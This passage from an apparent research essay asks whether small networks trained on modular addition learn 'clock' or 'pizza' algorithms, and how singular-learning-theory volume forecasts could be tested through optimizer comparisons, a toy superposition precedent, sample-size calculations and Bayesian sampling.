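But the modified rule changes more than the path training takes. Sager and colleagues' optimizer adds weight decay to the gradient, so rescaling the gradient also changes the balance between the two for each neuron. When they rescaled only the decay, the share of neurons in use again rose to 0.99. When they rescaled the gradient and the decay together, it stayed at 0.57. So the modified rule seems to work by changing which weight settings training can settle at. An end-state account could still be right if it used the penalty the optimizer actually applies to each neuron instead of the plain norm. In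 a volume account, this would mean changing the prior.

When Sager and colleagues used AdamW, the share of neurons in use was already 0.91 under the ordinary rule and rose only to 0.96 under the modified one. The switch from AdamW in 2023 to Adam in 2025 could therefore also affect whether networks learn clocks or pizzas.

Every learning rule that generalised, including eight alternatives to Adam, led to the same wave-based computation. To check for pizzas, Sager and colleagues fitted the logits with the clock formula and then added the pizza formula, which explained at most another 0.12% of the variance, compared with 19% for an artificial pizza. As a second check, they measured distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 for their main learning rules. With p = 31, a correct logit that varied at random, with no connection to a − b, would score about 0.984.

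These checks are convincing, but a network that concatenates its inputs was unlikely to learn a pizza anyway, so the experiment does not show whether a different learning rule could turn clocks into pizzas in a transformer. The algorithms learned under the two rules are also only loosely the same. The clock formula explained 57% of the variance in the logits under the ordinary rule and 42% under the modified one, although the fitted formula alone classified every unseen pair correctly.

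### A precedent in a smaller network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares different solutions within one architecture, as a test on clocks and pizzas should. The network compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has a direction in a plane, and in good solutions these directions form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon leaves one out, which raises the loss but frees three weights and so lowers λ by 3/2.

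| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The pentagon has the lower free energy when there are few training examples, because its λ is lower, but the hexagon has the lower free energy when there are many, because its loss is lower. The formula predicts that the switch happens at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that an ideal Bayesian learner would have after seeing the data. They sorted the samples by their number of corners and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples.

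Gradient training behaved differently from the Bayesian learner. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, enough for a Bayesian learner to prefer the hexagon. They started 400 of these runs from posterior samples for only 100 examples. Some networks moved from four-sided solutions to pentagons, but they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon. They note that this step may be possible but very unlikely, and that a barrier of high loss between two solutions can prevent it. So even for a network with only 18 adjustable values, a free-energy forecast that was right about the Bayesian learner would have been wrong about gradient training.

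### Choosing a setting and an outcome

Researchers would first need a setting where both clocks and pizzas occur. In a pilot, they could fix the width, train 20 networks with the 2023 recipe at each of several attention rates, and choose the rate that gives the most even mixture. A narrow network would require much less computation in the later steps. At width 32, the transformer has about 16,000 adjustable values, compared with roughly 210,000 at the default width. All later runs would use the chosen setting and the same training pairs, and differ only in their starting weights.

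The researchers would then fix the cut-offs for "clock", "pizza" and "neither", for example based on how strongly each isolated circle's correct logit varies with a − b. They could use the phase differences in the hidden layer as a second outcome.

The pilot's counts show roughly how common each algorithm is, so the forecasters should not see them. They could receive ten clock networks and ten pizza networks, measure the loss, λ and weight norm of each, and write down the share of pizza networks they expect in new runs.

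### Turning the measurements into forecasts

The norm account makes the simplest prediction, which is that all or nearly all runs should produce whichever algorithm needs the smaller norm to reach the same minimum margin.

A volume forecast requires much greater precision. With 2,785 training pairs, a difference of 0.11 in λ changes the predicted split from 50:50 to 70:30. Published estimates of λ vary by far more than that. Unless the estimates improve, forecasters could realistically predict only "almost all clocks" or "almost all pizzas", or make no prediction.

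The volume account also implies a sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas. The share of pizzas goes from 10% to 90% when the difference in free energy changes by only 4.4, which is equivalent to a change of 0.55 in λ. In a network with thousands of weights, a small step in the attention rate could easily cause that change. If mixed outcomes occurred over a wide range of attention rates, the starting weights would probably matter more than volume.

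Changing the amount of training data would give a forecast that doesn't depend on the unknown constants in the free energy, because they stay the same and cancel. If clocks and pizzas fit the data equally well, the odds between them change with n only through the factor n^(λ_clock − λ_pizza). Training on 80% of the table instead of 50% multiplies n by 1.6. If the two values of λ differ by 2, the odds shift by a factor of 1.6², or 2.56, towards the algorithm with the lower λ, which would turn a 50:50 split into about 72:28. Chen and colleagues also tested free energy by changing the amount of data, although the loss also mattered in their network.

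### How many networks to train

Suppose the forecast is 50:50 and the true split is 70:30. A common standard is to allow a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and to require an 80% chance of rejecting this wrong one. The usual approximation for the number of labelled networks is

N ≈ [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.7 · 0.3)) / 0.2]² ≈ 47

An exact calculation shows that 49 networks are enough to test the 50:50 forecast. The researchers would reject it if at least 32 of the 49 had the same label. This would happen 4.4% of the time if the forecast were correct and 81% of the time if the true split were 70:30.

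Comparing two measured shares, such as those for two amounts of training data, takes more networks because both shares are uncertain. If only 34% of runs were circular, as on the 2023 map, about three training runs would be needed for each labelled network.

| Comparison | Labelled networks | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| One measured share with a 50:50 forecast | 49 | about 143 |
| Two measured shares | 93 in each group | about 271 in each group |

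### Bayesian sampling and restarts

As in Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers would also sample from the Bayesian posterior at the chosen setting and label the samples with the same rule. The prior would have to resemble the weight decay used in training. Sampling is much harder here than in a network with 18 adjustable values. The counts are usable only if they agree between samplers started from clocks and samplers started from pizzas.

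If the sampling works, there are four possible results:

| Bayesian samples | Gradient training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forecast | Matches the forecast | The volume account passes the test at this setting |
| Match the forecast | Differs | The volume estimates are good, but training doesn't follow volume |
| Differ | Matches the forecast | The volume estimates are wrong, and the forecast succeeded by luck |
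| Differ | Differs | The volume estimates are wrong, so only a direct comparison of the two sets of counts can test the account |

In a final experiment, the researchers could take trained pizza networks from a slightly lower attention rate and trained clock networks from a slightly higher one, then continue training both at the chosen setting. If the pizza networks became clocks but the clock networks stayed clocks, any pizzas in the original runs had probably not finished training. If both kinds persisted, the split would have to come from the starting weights or early training. Persistence would be meaningful because the strong weight decay in the 2023 recipe erases any structure that training does not keep rebuilding.

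Sager and colleagues' experiments suggest how long such a test might take. When they switched finished networks from the ordinary rule to the modified one, the share of neurons in use rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs. When they switched networks in the other direction, the share fell from 0.99 to 0.67 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling. Networks that kept their original rule hardly changed. A clock or pizza that looks stable after 20,000 more epochs might therefore still be changing slowly.

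Researchers could also test when during training the algorithm is settled. They could save a network at several points, make copies with small random changes to the weights, and finish training each copy. Without these changes, the copies would follow essentially the same path, because the 2023 recipe uses the whole training set at every step. If copies from epoch 500 ended up with different labels but copies from epoch 2,000 always agreed, the algorithm would have been settled between those epochs. Proponents of an end-state account would then have to explain why an outcome settled so early favours the solution with more volume or a smaller norm at epoch 20,000.
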